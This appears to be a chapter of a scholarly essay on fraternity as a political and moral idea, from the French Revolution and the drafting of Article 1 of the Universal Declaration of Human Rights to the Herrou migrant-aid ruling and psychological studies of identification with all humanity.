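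The sugar boycott is the best evidence of personal sacrifice, though households had another reason to give up sugar because the revolt in Saint-Domingue had raised its price. The London bookseller William Fox (no relation of the politician) wrote the pamphlet that did most to start the boycott, and he argued mainly from arithmetic. He claimed that a family that used five pounds of sugar a week would prevent the enslavement or murder of one fellow creature by abstaining for twenty-one months, which comes to about 455 pounds. Fox held his readers responsible because their money paid for the trade, and that reason applied equally to customers who thought of Africans as strangers.

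## Fraternity as a public principle, from the French Revolution to the Universal Declaration

The French Revolution began in 1789, two years after British campaigners chose a seal on which an African asks whether he is a brother. The revolution's leaders soon made brotherhood part of the language of government. The Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen, adopted that August, proclaims liberty and equality but does not mention fraternity. The word became official mainly through festivals and oaths.

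### From the festivals to "fraternity or death"

In the winter of 1789–90, companies of the National Guard, the new citizens' militia, began meeting companies from neighbouring towns and swearing to help one another. On 14 July 1790, a year after the fall of the Bastille, Paris held a national version, the Festival of the Federation. Guardsmen from all over the kingdom swore to be faithful to the nation, the law and the king, and to stay united with all the French by unbreakable bonds of fraternity. They also promised to protect property, tax collection and the free movement of grain within the kingdom, so a hungry town that stopped grain bound for the next town was breaking a fraternal oath.

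These brothers were Frenchmen, mostly of some means, because the Guard largely excluded anyone who paid less than a minimum amount of tax. In December 1790 the deputy Maximilien Robespierre argued for admitting poorer men and proposed that guardsmen wear the words "Liberty, Equality, Fraternity" on their chests. The Assembly adopted neither idea.

By late 1792 France was a republic at war with Austria and Prussia, and its armies had entered Belgium. On 19 November the National Convention, the elected assembly, promised "fraternity and aid" to all peoples who wished to recover their liberty, whatever their ancestry or religion, and told the government to give its generals the necessary orders. Preachers had often called foreigners brothers, but states had rarely promised them help on that ground.

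A second decree, on 15 December, told the generals to abolish nobility and feudal dues wherever they went, and to make the local population share the army's costs. It added that France would treat as an enemy any people that refused liberty and equality and wanted to keep its prince. In November foreigners had only to ask for help, but a month later they also had to accept the changes France wanted for them. Robespierre had warned in January 1792 that nobody likes armed missionaries. In April 1793, with the war going badly, Georges Danton persuaded the Convention to promise not to interfere in other countries' governments. The Convention had promised more help than it could give, and Danton pointed out that the November decree might commit France to helping a few patriots who wanted a revolution in China.

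During 1793 the formula "liberty, equality, fraternity or death" spread across walls and official papers. It could mean that its users would die rather than give up fraternity, or that anyone who refused fraternity would die. The writer Nicolas Chamfort, an early supporter of the Revolution, took it the second way and paraphrased it as "Be my brother or I'll kill you". Revolutionary courts sentenced about 17,000 people to death in 1793 and 1794. Unlike kinship by blood, fraternity by oath can be lost, because a man who breaks his oath becomes a traitor. The Convention was harsher with traitors than with foreigners who had sworn nothing. Paul had likewise told the Corinthians to shun a "so-called brother" but not an outsider.

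### Cloots and the republic of the human race

Jean-Baptiste de Cloots (1755–1794), a rich baron of Dutch descent from Cleves in Prussia, took the idea of brotherhood further than any other revolutionary. He renamed himself Anacharsis, after a legendary foreign sage who visited Athens, and called himself the orator of the human race. In June 1790 he led 36 foreigners into the National Assembly to ask for places at the Festival of the Federation on behalf of the peoples of the world. In August 1792 the Assembly made him a French citizen, along with George Washington and the British abolitionists William Wilberforce and Thomas Clarkson. The voters of the Oise, north of Paris, then elected him to the Convention.

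Cloots argued that only the whole human race could be sovereign, because a sovereign has no superior and any nation with neighbours must accept the limits they set. In April 1793 he asked the Convention to declare humanity the only sovereign, and to admit to its "fraternal association" any person or district that accepted this. He expected wars to stop once there were no separate states to fight them. He also suggested replacing the name "French" with *Germain*, which means "German" but also describes brothers who share both parents. His plan did not depend on common ancestry, and it excluded only those who rejected its principle. But Paris was to be its centre, and a Belgian with French troops quartered on him might have suspected that the union of humanity would in practice be French.

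The Convention did not adopt the plan. In December 1793 Robespierre attacked Cloots at the Jacobin Club, the leading political society, asking whether its members could regard a German baron as a patriot. He complained that Cloots had scorned the title of French citizen and wanted only to be a citizen of the world. The club expelled him. Later that month the Convention barred people born abroad from representing the French, which removed Cloots and the English-born writer Thomas Paine, and the authorities imprisoned both men. Paine survived, but Cloots was convicted with a group of radicals of joining a foreign plot and guillotined on 24 March 1794.

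Anacharsis Cloots's foreign birth was only one reason for his downfall. He had also campaigned against Christianity, a campaign Robespierre thought dangerous, and had joined a faction that lost. But in April 1793 Robespierre himself had proposed that a new declaration of rights call men of all countries brothers. Eight months later, when France feared invasion, he used Cloots's birthplace against him.

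### From "All men are brothers" to the workers of all countries

German craftsmen living in Paris founded the League of the Just, a secret society, in 1836. Its motto was "All men are brothers". In June 1847 its delegates, including Friedrich Engels, met in London and renamed it the Communist League. They replaced the motto with "Working men of all countries, unite!" According to a later story, Karl Marx said there were many men whose brother he did not wish to be. He and Engels ended the *Communist Manifesto* with the new motto in 1848.

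The purpose of the change is clear when a master tailor cuts his journeymen's wages. Under the old motto he is their brother, which may discourage them from resisting him. The new motto is a call to join with people who share their interests, including foreign tailors whom the master might hire to break a strike. The bond now rests on a shared position in the economy, and the motto openly excludes employers.

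Events in Paris seemed to support Marx and Engels. After the revolution of February 1848, the new republic took "Liberty, Equality, Fraternity" as its official motto. At first the government acted on it. A decree of 27 April abolished slavery in the French colonies as a flagrant violation of the three principles, freeing about 250,000 people. The decree is much clearer evidence than the abolitionist medallion that fraternity influenced conduct, because officials cited it as a reason in the law itself. In June, however, the government moved to close the workshops it had opened for the Paris unemployed, many workers rebelled, and troops killed thousands of them. Marx wrote a few days later that fraternity between classes with opposed interests had found its true expression in civil war.

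A defender of the old motto can reply that people can use "brother" to accuse someone as well as to call for peace. Paul told the Corinthians that it was worse to cheat a brother than to be cheated, and on that view the master tailor is wronging his own family. The narrower bond among workers did not hold better under strain. In 1867 British trade unions gave money to the bronze workers of Paris during a lockout, and the workers won. But in August 1914 the German and French socialist parties both voted to fund a war in which their members would kill one another.

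### Schmitt: fighting in humanity's name

Marx objected that universal brotherhood hides conflict. The German jurist Carl Schmitt argued in *The Concept of the Political* (first published in 1927) that speaking for all humanity makes conflict crueller. He thought politics depends on distinguishing friend from enemy. An enemy is still a human being, so humanity as a whole cannot have an enemy, "at least not on this planet". Any war in humanity's name must therefore be a war between some people and others. The side that claims to speak for humanity denies its opponent's humanity and treats the opponent as an outlaw. A state can make peace with an ordinary rival that retreats behind its border, but if it sees its opponent as a monster, it has no reason to stop at the border.

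The decree of December 1792 fits this account fairly well, because it treated people who refused France's offer of fraternity as enemies. In *The Terror of Natural Right* (2009), the historian Dan Edelstein shows how revolutionaries called their political opponents "enemies of the human race", an old legal term for pirates and tyrants, and argues that this helped to justify killing them. In May 1794 the Convention ordered its armies to take no British or Hanoverian prisoners.

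But Schmitt's argument overlooks that someone can claim to act for humanity without denying that the opponent belongs to it. A court that tries a man for crimes against humanity gives him a lawyer because he is human, and the laws of war protect wounded enemies for the same reason. French soldiers mostly ignored the order of 1794, so the Convention's rhetoric did not determine how they fought. The record of the Nazis, whose party Schmitt joined in 1933 and whose racial laws he publicly defended, also counts against his prediction. They fought in the name of a race and rejected the idea of a common humanity, and their war was far more inhuman than those fought by states that claimed to speak for mankind. Schmitt was right that conquerors are tempted to claim they act for humanity, and a useful check on anyone who does is whether captured opponents keep their protection.

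### Pateman: the rule of brothers

In *The Sexual Contract* (1988), the British political theorist Carole Pateman argues that the word "fraternity" is more accurate than its users realise, because it names a bond between men that replaced the rule of fathers with the rule of brothers. She starts with the seventeenth century, when defenders of monarchy such as Robert Filmer derived the king's power from Adam's power as a father. John Locke and other social contract theorists replied that grown sons are free and equal, so nobody can rule them without their consent. Pateman argues that this reply ended only the father's rule over his sons, though political theorists usually treat it as the end of patriarchy. The contract theorists still treated a husband's authority over his wife as natural, so, she argues, the men who made the imagined contract gained equality with one another and kept their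 power over women.

Much in French history supports her. In October 1793 the Convention banned women's political clubs. The Civil Code of 1804 required a wife to obey her husband. The republic that made fraternity part of its motto in 1848 gave the vote to all adult men, but French women did not vote until 1945.

The record of the 1790s is more mixed, though. A law of 1792 let husbands and wives divorce on the same grounds, and laws of 1793 and 1794 gave daughters the same inheritance as sons. Brothers who only wanted to divide their father's power had little reason to share his land with their sisters. Pateman could answer that these daughters still became wives under a husband's authority, and that Napoleon soon reversed much of what women had gained. Women also appealed to the motto. The seamstress and teacher Jeanne Deroin stood for the French legislature in 1849, although the law did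 not allow it, and argued that an all-male assembly contradicted the republic's principles. On her view, men were applying a good principle inconsistently and could correct this by including women, whereas on Pateman's view, excluding women is part of what made the men brothers, so a change of wording would not end the exclusion.

### Arendt: friends instead of brothers

Hannah Arendt, a German-Jewish philosopher who fled the Nazis, criticized fraternity on different grounds in her 1959 speech accepting the city of Hamburg's Lessing Prize. She thought that brotherly warmth flourishes among persecuted people, who huddle together because their persecutors have shut them out of public life. She admired this warmth, but said that it had never survived the hour of liberation by even a minute. She thought the French revolutionaries had tried to acquire it through compassion for the persecuted,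 which she believed was impossible for people who were not persecuted themselves.

Hannah Arendt thought politics needs the kind of friendship Lessing described, in which people talk about the world they share and go on disagreeing. She believed that people who are close without any distance between them have nothing to discuss. Her example was a German and a Jew who were friends under the Nazis. If they had asked each other, "Are we not both human beings?", she thought, they would have been evading the reality around them. They should instead have said, "A German and a Jew, and friends."

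One difficulty is that people choose their friends, usually after some conversation, so friendship offers little to a refugee at the door whom nobody has met. He needs food before any discussion, and the householder who hides him may never come to like him. Arendt could answer that rights and laws should protect strangers, and that she was describing what citizens need to run a common world. But people must care enough about strangers to pass those laws.

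The ending of the play she relied on also supports her argument less than she suggests. In Lessing's *Nathan the Wise* (1779), set in Jerusalem during the Crusades, a Jewish merchant, a Christian knight and the Muslim sultan Saladin become friends. In the last scene they discover that the knight and Nathan's adopted daughter are brother and sister, and that Saladin is their uncle. The play ends with the family embracing. Nathan is the only one of them without a blood tie, and he belongs because he brought up the girl and won the others' friendship. Lessing seems to have wanted both kinship and friendship to unite the characters.

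### How Article 1 came to speak of brotherhood

Arendt's account helps to explain why fraternity appealed to the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1947 and 1948. René Cassin, the French member of the drafting committee, was a Jewish lawyer who had joined Charles de Gaulle in London in 1940, and the Nazis had murdered more than twenty of his relatives. The collaborationist Vichy government had replaced the republican motto with "Work, Family, Fatherland". Cassin told the committee that he had alluded to liberty, equality and fraternity because people had forgotten these principles during the war.

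The committee's first working paper was an outline by the secretariat of the United Nations (UN), which began with the individual's duty of loyalty to the state. Eleanor Roosevelt, who chaired the committee, objected on behalf of the United States that this concerned the right of a state and not of a human being. At the same meeting, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 2nd meeting* (1947), Cassin asked the committee to add the unity of the human race or family, equal treatment for everyone, and "solidarity and fraternity among men". A few days later he put these ideas at the beginning of his own draft. People have often called Cassin the author of the Declaration, which *René Cassin and the Daughter of Time* (1989) considers misleading because so many people and governments worked on it, but the family language in Article 1 owes more to him than to anyone else. The drafters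 rewrote it several times:

| Version | What it says about kinship |
|---|---|
| Cassin's revised draft, June 1947 | "All men are brothers", "members of one family" and endowed with reason |
| Committee's text, 20 June 1947 | "All men are brothers", and reason and conscience make them members of one family |
| Text before the Commission on Human Rights, May 1948 | "All men" should act towards one another "like brothers" |
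| Text the Commission voted for, May 1948 | "All people, men and women" should act "in a spirit of brotherhood" |
| Final text, December 1948 | "All human beings" should act "in a spirit of brotherhood" |

Cassin's wording, in the United Nations' *Revised Suggestions Submitted by the Representative of France*, presents freedom and equality as belonging to members of one family. This is a weak argument, because few families treat all their members as free and equal. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 8th meeting* (1947), Cassin defended the wording as a way to communicate the idea of reciprocal duties. He thought most people would understand "men are brothers" more easily than legal language about mutual obligations.

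At that meeting the Chinese delegate, P. C. Chang, said that reason was not enough. He wanted to add an idea that he translated literally as "two-man-mindedness" and more freely as "sympathy" or "consciousness of his fellow men". He was almost certainly thinking of *ren*, the Confucian virtue of benevolence, whose written character combines the signs for "person" and "two". Mencius had ranked *ren* below affection for kin, so Chang was proposing a concern for others that Confucians had distinguished from family feeling. On 20 June the British delegate suggested the word "conscience". Chang accepted it but said the text still needed another word with a moral meaning. None was added, so "conscience" is the nearest the article comes to *ren*, though it suggests an inner judge more than sympathy for another person.

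The Soviet delegate, Vladimir Koretsky, made two objections that day, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 13th meeting* (1947). He warned that basing the right to life on reason might seem to justify the Nazi killing of mentally disabled people. This is a serious problem for any ethics that rests on reason alone. Kinship avoids it because a disabled child is no less a member of the family. He also said that "all men" reflected the historical mastery of men over women. The Australian delegate, Ralph Harry, thought the problem insoluble because he could find no other word, Roosevelt said that people customarily used "mankind" for both sexes, and the committee kept "all men".

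Hansa Mehta, an Indian campaigner for independence and women's rights, raised the matter again when the full Commission met in Geneva that December. According to a United Nations record, she disliked both "all men" and "like brothers" because she thought they were out of date and people might interpret them to exclude women. The Commission kept both phrases for the time being. The United Nations' *Synopsis of the Texts of the Draft Declaration on Human Rights* (1948) shows that they were still in the draft the following May.

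By then the UN's Commission on the Status of Women had taken up the cause, led by the Danish diplomat Bodil Begtrup. *The Gender Equality*, a National History Day student project that cites the UN records, describes what happened next. Amalia Ledón of Mexico told the human rights commission that "all men" was ambiguous. The Belgian delegate suggested "all human beings", which she preferred. The human rights commission instead adopted an Indian and British text that began "All people, men and women", by 11 votes to none with 6 abstentions. The secretariat then typed "All human beings" by mistake, and nobody corrected it. In *Article by Article*, Johannes Morsink, the leading historian of the drafting, attributes the opening words to this error, though he calls them felicitous.

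The women removed "men" and "brothers", but not "brotherhood". According to Columbia University's *Article 1*, the drafters considered mentioning sisters and decided it was unnecessary. Article 1 of the Declaration gives women the equal rights that the brothers of 1793 and 1848 withheld, so in this case women changed what the bond covered, though Pateman might call this a small gain because the bond keeps its male name. The official Chinese version refers to the spirit of the relation between *xiong* and *di*, an elder and a younger brother, which adds a ranking by age that the English "brotherhood" lacks.

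### No common father

The next dispute, in the autumn of 1948, was about why people should treat one another as brothers. In the draft, people were endowed "by nature" with reason and conscience. Brazil wanted the article to state that God had created human beings in his image. The United Nations' *Ninety-Ninth Meeting* (1948) records replies from India and France. Lakshmi Menon of India said that countries with different beliefs agreed that people should live together in freedom and brotherhood, and asked Brazil to withdraw its amendment for the sake of unanimity. Salomon Grumbach of France quoted the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who thought that nations should try to agree on human rights but need not agree on where they came from. Chang supported deleting "by nature" to avoid a theological debate, and the delegates deleted the phrase by 29 votes to 4, with 9 abstentions.

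As a result, Article 1 calls for brotherhood without naming a common father, a common ancestor or any other reason why people are kin. Pope Francis later argued in *Fratelli tutti* that brotherhood could have no stable basis without a Father of all. The delegates had a practical reason to leave the question open, since Christians, Muslims, Confucians and communists could all vote for brotherhood without agreeing on its basis. But the article offers no argument to someone who asks why a stranger should count as a brother. The only possible grounds in the text are reason and conscience. The Lebanese philosopher Charles Malik insisted on keeping them because they distinguish human beings from animals, and Douglass had appealed to a similar distinction when he argued for Black equality.

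### A duty that nobody can claim

Cassin's draft of Article 1 stated as fact that "All men are brothers." A later draft dropped that claim but kept the obligation, under which people "should act towards one another like brothers." The final text loosened the comparison further with the wording "in a spirit of brotherhood," meaning that people should behave as good brothers would. Article 1 thus keeps only part of the kinship metaphor, the conduct and some of the feeling.

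The delegates noticed that Article 1 did not seem to state a right. In the final debates the Cuban delegate, Guy Pérez Cisneros, argued that it stated a fact and should go into the preamble. The Norwegian delegate replied that the articles carried more legal weight because they were definite pledges. According to Columbia University's account, 26 countries voted against the move, 6 voted for it and 10 abstained. The six included South Africa, whose new government was introducing apartheid.

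The clause on brotherhood does not state a fact either, and it differs from a right, which normally lets its holder claim something from somebody. The right not to be tortured, for instance, lets a prisoner demand that his guards stop. Nobody can demand to be treated in a spirit of brotherhood in the same way, because a court cannot order people to feel fraternal. Most of the Declaration's other articles are directed mainly at governments, while this clause is about how every person should treat every other. Its wording, "should", is also closer to advice than to a command.

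The drafters disagreed about whether the document should mention duties at all. The United Nations' *Summary Record of the Fifty-First Meeting* (1948) reports the May 1948 debate on Article 2, in which Mehta said that the Commission was drafting a declaration of rights, not duties. Karim Azkoul of Lebanon answered that the first articles could mention duties because they laid the foundation for the rights that followed. Chang wanted people to recognise the rights of others voluntarily, and thought the emphasis should be on education rather than restraint. He later defended keeping the brotherhood clause at the front of the Declaration, arguing that the list of rights would seem more selfish without it. This is probably the best case for the clause, because someone who reads only the rights learns what to demand, and the first article reminds him that other people may demand the same from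 him.

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on 10 December 1948. No state voted against it and eight abstained, including the Soviet Union and South Africa. The clause had no immediate effect on its sponsors. French troops had spent much of the drafting period crushing a revolt in the French colony of Madagascar, killing many thousands of people.

### The farmer in the Roya valley

Seventy years later a French court drew a legal rule from fraternity. Cédric Herrou, an olive farmer in the Roya valley near the Italian border, had fed and housed migrants who crossed the mountains. According to Éduscol's *La Fraternité*, a guide for French teachers, an appeal court gave him a four-month suspended sentence in August 2017 for driving nearly 200 people without papers from the border to his home and setting up a camp for them. Pierre-Alain Mannoni had been convicted of driving three Eritrean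 women. Both men asked the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, to rule on the offence.

The law punished anyone who helped a foreigner to enter, travel through or stay in France illegally with up to five years in prison and a fine of 30,000 euros. Its exceptions covered only help with staying. Close relatives, including the foreigner's brothers and sisters, could not be prosecuted for such help. Nor could unrelated helpers who took nothing in return and gave legal advice, food, shelter, medical care or other help that protected the person's dignity or physical safety. Herrou could therefore lawfully shelter a man but could be prosecuted for driving him to the shelter.

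The Constitutional Council's *Decision no. 2018-717/718 QPC of 6 July 2018* (2018) begins from the motto in the French constitution and reasons as follows:

1. The constitution names fraternity in its motto and twice mentions a common ideal of liberty, equality and fraternity, so fraternity is a principle with constitutional value.
2. From this principle follows a freedom to help others for humanitarian reasons, whether or not they are in the country legally.
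3. Foreigners have no general and absolute right to enter or live in France, and preventing illegal immigration is part of keeping public order, which also has constitutional value.
4. Parliament must balance fraternity against public order.
5. Parliament failed to do so when it made all help with travel a crime, even when the help was humanitarian and incidental to giving somebody a place to stay.

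The Council also ruled that courts must read the list of permitted help as covering any other humanitarian act. It gave Parliament until December to change the law, but applied the exemption for humanitarian transport at once. Parliament amended the law that September, and in May 2020 an appeal court in Lyon acquitted Herrou.

The Council did not extend this protection to people who help migrants enter France. It reasoned that bringing a migrant into the country creates an illegal situation, whereas driving one who is already there does not necessarily do so. A farmer who finds an exhausted man on the French side of the border and drives him home for the night is now protected, but one who picks him up a kilometre away in Italy and brings him across still commits an offence, even if he acts from the same concern and takes no money. Helpers who are paid, or whose purpose is not humanitarian,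 also remain liable.

Article 1 states an unenforceable duty to act fraternally, whereas the Council's ruling protects people who choose to act fraternally without obliging anyone to do so. Mathonnet (2018), in *Plaidoirie de Me Paul Mathonnet*, his speech to the Council for several aid groups, had asked for this protection and not for a constitutional duty of fraternity. Under the ruling, a migrant benefits only if he meets someone willing to help him, and he cannot demand a bed.

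Within those limits, the ruling widened concern in practice. The old law had given a migrant's relatives more freedom to help than strangers, and the Council relied on a family word, fraternity, to give strangers more of that freedom. Yet neither group may help a migrant enter France. A migrant's brother may lawfully shelter him in France but breaks the law by driving him in from Italy.

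## Experiments and surveys on seeing humanity as one family

Cédric Herrou risked prison for driving migrants to his farm, while people who hid Jews from the Nazis risked death and often endangered their own children. When the political scientist Kristen Monroe interviewed some of these rescuers, many described humanity as a family. Psychologists have since used a questionnaire to measure this outlook, and others have tried to produce it with talks, speeches and pictures of the Earth. As in the trials of loving-kindness meditation, the experimenters could compare people who encountered the idea with similar people who did not.

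### What the rescuers said

Monroe's *The Heart of Altruism* (1996) compares entrepreneurs, philanthropists, winners of heroism awards, and rescuers of Jews. According to *Unlocal Hero* (2012), a review of the book, she chose the rescuers from people who had received a medal from Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial. *The role of early intergroup experiences for identification with all humanity* (Hamer and McFarland, 2023) quotes her conclusion that altruists see themselves as part of all mankind, and that ties to family, religion or nation do not explain what they do. She wrote that the idea of "belonging to one human family" came up "over and over again".

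Monroe told the Los Angeles Times (1997) about a German-born woman in Holland who rescued Jews and helped the Dutch Resistance, although this endangered her children's lives. Monroe said the woman made little distinction between family and strangers. This is close to what Aristotle feared from Plato's common family. The woman may have loved her children as much as any mother does, but she exposed them to avoidable danger.

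In *The Hand of Compassion*, Monroe later used interviews with five rescuers to argue that neither religion nor reasoning explains their conduct. She thinks they acted as they did because of how they saw themselves in relation to others, which made turning Jews away unimaginable. One rescuer told her that "the hand of compassion was faster than the calculus of reason". Singer thinks reasoning does most to widen concern, but someone who finds a fugitive at the door may have no time to reason.

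Monroe's evidence is vivid but thin. In a critical review, *Past the Whirlpool of Selfishness*, Collins notes that Monroe classed only ten of her interviewees as pure altruists. They explained their conduct decades later, after they had been honoured for it. Monroe's interviews also can't show how many people thought of humanity as one family and still turned Jews away.

Collins adds that a much larger study, Samuel and Pearl Oliner's *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), found a different pattern. The Oliners interviewed more than 400 rescuers, as well as people who had lived under the same occupation but rescued no one. About half of the rescuers had acted mainly because a group they respected, such as a church or a resistance network, asked or expected them to. Roughly a third had responded to the distress of a particular person, and only about one in nine had acted mainly on a principle.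 Rescuers were also more likely than non-rescuers to describe close relationships with their parents. Belief in one human family was therefore only one of several reasons people became rescuers, and for many of them a smaller group mattered more.

### A scale for identification with all humanity

McFarland, Webb and Brown (2012) published the Identification With All Humanity Scale, a questionnaire, in *All Humanity Is My Ingroup*. They took the idea from the psychologists Alfred Adler and Abraham Maslow, who thought that fully mature people care about all humanity. *Identification With All Humanity as a Moral Concept and Psychological Construct*, which summarizes research with the scale, begins with Monroe's finding about the rescuers.

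Respondents answer nine questions about three groups: people in their community, people in their country and people all over the world. They say, for example, how close they feel to each group, how often they call its members "we", and how much they want to help them when they are in need. In one question, which uses the kinship metaphor itself, they say how much they think of each group as "family".

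*Further Examination of the Factor Structure and Validity* found that answers to the nine questions fall into two clusters. *Perceived parenting and identification with all humanity* describes the first four questions as measuring a "bond" with humanity and the last four as measuring "concern" for it. The question about family is one of the first four, but the concern questions strongly influence how the scale relates to other measures. People who think of humanity as family also tend to care what happens to it, but some have more of the bond than the concern, or the reverse.

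The scoring method also matters. Suppose Anna answers 5, the highest mark, for her community, her country and the world, while Ben answers 2, 2 and 4. Anna identifies more with humanity on a simple average of the answers about the world. McFarland and his colleagues advised researchers to compare each person's answers about the world with those of people who feel the same about their community and country, and Ben would probably score higher on that method. Many researchers still use the simple average, although it may partly measure a general warmth towards people or a habit of ticking high numbers.

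Hamer and McFarland list studies in which high scorers were more likely to give blood, volunteer, support international charities and refugees, and forgive former enemy nations. Results from the scale also don't support Carl Schmitt's fear that people who speak for humanity will treat opponents more cruelly, though a questionnaire can't refute him because he was writing about states at war. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, a study of utilitarian attitudes, identification correlated at 0.33 with the belief that we should help everyone impartially and at −0.19 with willingness to harm some people for the sake of a greater number.

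Much of this evidence is self-reported. *Identifying with all humanity predicts cooperative health behaviors and helpful responding* used a score for health precautions during the Covid pandemic and answers to four imagined dilemmas about helping as its outcomes. Someone who wants to look caring will give high answers both to such questions and to the scale measuring identification with humanity, and this alone could produce a correlation.

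In *Does Activating the Human Identity Improve Health-Related Behaviors During COVID-19?*, Sparkman, Kleive and Ngu (2022) measured behaviour by inviting Americans to search long lists of numbers and giving a few cents to a pandemic charity for each number they found. The amount people raised correlated with their scores on the scale at 0.10 among students and 0.08 in a broader sample, so the scale accounted for about 1 per cent of the differences in how much people raised. The students raised an average of only five cents out of a possible dollar, which left little for any questionnaire to predict.

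Research on how people come to identify with humanity bears on Mencius's belief that care for others grows out of love at home. According to The Psychologist, McFarland and his colleagues expected that neglected or spoiled children would fail to develop concern for humanity, and that affection without harsh punishment might give it a foundation. Later studies mostly did not support this. Hamer and McFarland report that one study found no link with seven features of parenting, and another found only a weak link with parents' acceptance and encouragement of independence. In their own samples of 313 American students and 1,000 Poles, the adults who identified most with humanity were those who remembered mixing with, helping or being helped by people from other groups as they grew up. These findings rely on memory, and people who identify with humanity may recall such encounters more readily.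 Still, the result suggests that love learned at home needs contact with outsiders before it spreads.

### A talk about common ancestors

Other research examines identity fusion, a feeling of oneness with a group. Psychologists usually measure it by asking people to choose among pictures in which two circles, one for themselves and one for the group, overlap to different degrees. People who feel strongly fused with a group are more willing to give it money, fight for it and die for it. Researchers trace fusion to life-changing experiences that members share and to a belief that they share ancestry or biology.

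Most research on fusion concerns families, soldiers or nations. Reinhardt and Whitehouse (2024), in *Why care for humanity?*, asked whether the same two sources could bind people to the whole species. To test shared ancestry, they showed Americans a humorous talk by the journalist A. J. Jacobs. He explains that all people descend from common ancestors, shows that he is a distant cousin of various celebrities, and invites everybody to a family reunion in New York. One group watched the talk before answering questions and the other watched it afterwards. The researchers dropped anyone in either group who had not followed the talk, leaving 319 people.

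Participants chose among five pictures, scored from 1 to 5, for each of several groups. They also decided how to split an imaginary $100 between two people, a method that earlier research had found to predict how people split real money. The talk had these effects:

| Measure | Difference between those who had seen the talk and those who had not |
|---|---|
| Fusion with humanity | 0.34 higher |
| Fusion with Americans | 0.39 higher |
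| Fusion with the extended family | 0.34 higher |
| Fusion with the immediate family | 0.09 higher, which could be chance |
| Split between an American and a person from anywhere in the world | less than $1, which could be chance |
| Split between a member of the extended family and an American | $3.46 less favouritism, which could be chance |
| Split between a Democrat and a Republican | $6.05 closer to equal |

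The results for fusion count against the dilution objection. The talk raised people's fusion with humanity by about a third of a step on the scale, without lowering their fusion with those closer to them. It had this effect even though distant kinship gives no evolutionary reason to help, which fits the view that feelings of kinship depend on people's beliefs about who they are related to as well as on actual genetic relatedness.

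The results for money are harder to interpret. Participants who had not seen the talk gave the American only $51 and the other person $49, so there was little favouritism towards Americans for the talk to reduce. Reinhardt and Whitehouse suggest that the talk made participants care more about both people, so that the two changes cancelled out. In their data, each extra point of fusion with Americans went with about $4.07 more for the American, and each extra point of fusion with humanity went with about $4.07 more for the other person. By a rough calculation from the increases in the table, the American should gain about $1.60 and lose about $1.36, a net gain of 24 cents. The explanation is consistent with the data, but the researchers looked for it only after seeing the results. The task also can't show whether anyone would give up more of their own money, because participants divided a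 fixed sum between two other people.

The clearest change in how people treated others was towards political opponents. Fusion with the opposing party rose by 0.70 among Democrats and 0.77 among Republicans, while any change in fusion with their own party could have been due to chance. Jacobs mentions politicians from both sides, including Barack Obama and George H. W. Bush, so listeners may have responded to his even-handedness as well as to the ancestry. He also says he hopes people will treat one another better once they know they are related. The experiment therefore tests a friendly moral appeal based on kinship, and participants could guess its purpose. The researchers measured its effects within minutes and do not know how long they lasted.

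To test the effect of shared experience, Reinhardt and Whitehouse surveyed 933 American women, 481 of them mothers. The mothers felt more fused with the world's mothers than with the world's women (3.42 against 3.20). When dividing $100 between a random American and someone from anywhere in the world, they also gave more to a mother than to a woman ($61.83 against $53.78). Women without children felt much less fused with the world's mothers than with the world's women (1.73 against 3.19). So motherhood joins women across borders but separates them from other women, as the exclusion objection would predict. Yet women without children also gave slightly more to the world's mothers than to the world's women. The researchers suspect that mentioning the world's mothers reminded them of charity appeals and children in need.

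### Four speeches about the climate

A year later, Reinhardt and Whitehouse (2025) published *What kinds of speeches motivate climate action?*, an experiment in which participants had to give something up to be generous. They recorded four short speeches by Ralph Regenvanu, the climate minister of Vanuatu, a Pacific island state that suffers badly from cyclones. The speeches differed only in the middle. One gave the scientific evidence, one described the injustice of poor countries suffering most from a problem that rich ones caused, and one said that people on the far side of the world go through similar experiences. The fourth said, "We all descend from a common human ancestor", and concluded that people must think and act as members of one great family.

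The analysis covered 2,705 people in the United States, Britain and South Africa. Participants entered a lottery for £10 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a climate charity if they won. A comparison group decided before hearing any speech, and the others decided after hearing one of four speeches. All four speeches raised both fusion with humanity and donations. The speech about common ancestry raised fusion more than the others did, but donations rose by about the same amount after each speech.

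Calling humanity a family increased people's feeling of fusion more than a plain account of the evidence did, but it did not raise more money. In the comparison group, people with stronger feelings of fusion tended to offer more, from an average of £2.08 at the bottom of the scale to £3.44 at the top. The correlation was only 0.14, though, so the extra feeling from one short speech would add little. The speeches about ancestry and shared experience left people less sad, angry and helpless, which may matter to a campaign that wants supporters to stay involved.

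Who makes the appeal may also matter. In an earlier version of the experiment in Britain, Whitehouse delivered the speeches himself, and the one about common ancestry had no clear effect on fusion or donations. The researchers suggest that the claim may sound more authentic from a politician in the Global South than from a Western academic. If so, the kinship metaphor works better when the person on the outer circle uses it, as the abolitionists seem to have assumed when they had the African ask their question.

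### Four Chinese studies of the gap between near and far

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *People Who Identify with All of Humanity*, connected the identification scale with Fei Xiaotong's ripples. They asked young Chinese adults to place 18 kinds of people in four zones, scored from 3 for the inner circle of moral concern to 0 for outside moral concern. Family members and close friends scored highest, followed by fellow citizens and co-workers, then foreigners, refugees and people with a mental illness, whom the researchers called the fringes. Murderers and terrorists scored lowest. To measure how steeply a person's concern falls away, the researchers subtracted the average for the fringes from the average for family and friends.

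In the first study, of 301 people, those who identified more with humanity had a smaller gap between their concern for family and for foreigners, with a correlation of −0.37. The gap was smaller almost entirely because they cared more about those furthest from them, rather than less about family. For each extra point of identification, concern for the fringes was 0.28 higher, while concern for family and friends was 0.02 higher, an increase small enough to be chance.

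Zhao and colleagues conclude that identifying with humanity does not weaken concern for those closest to us. The evidence supports this, since a large fall in concern would have shown up, but a small one might not have. The average score for family and friends was 2.86 out of 3, so nearly everyone had put them in the top zone, and a man who cared a little less about his brother would probably still put him there. Two other surveys, of 303 and 297 people, again found a smaller gap among those who identified more with humanity (correlations of −0.27 and −0.25), but the researchers did not report separately whether concern for family had changed.

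In the last survey, the link disappeared among people who become very upset when they see others suffer. The researchers think these people avoid outsiders in distress to spare themselves. Mencius similarly says that a gentleman stays away from the kitchen because he cannot bear to see animals die.

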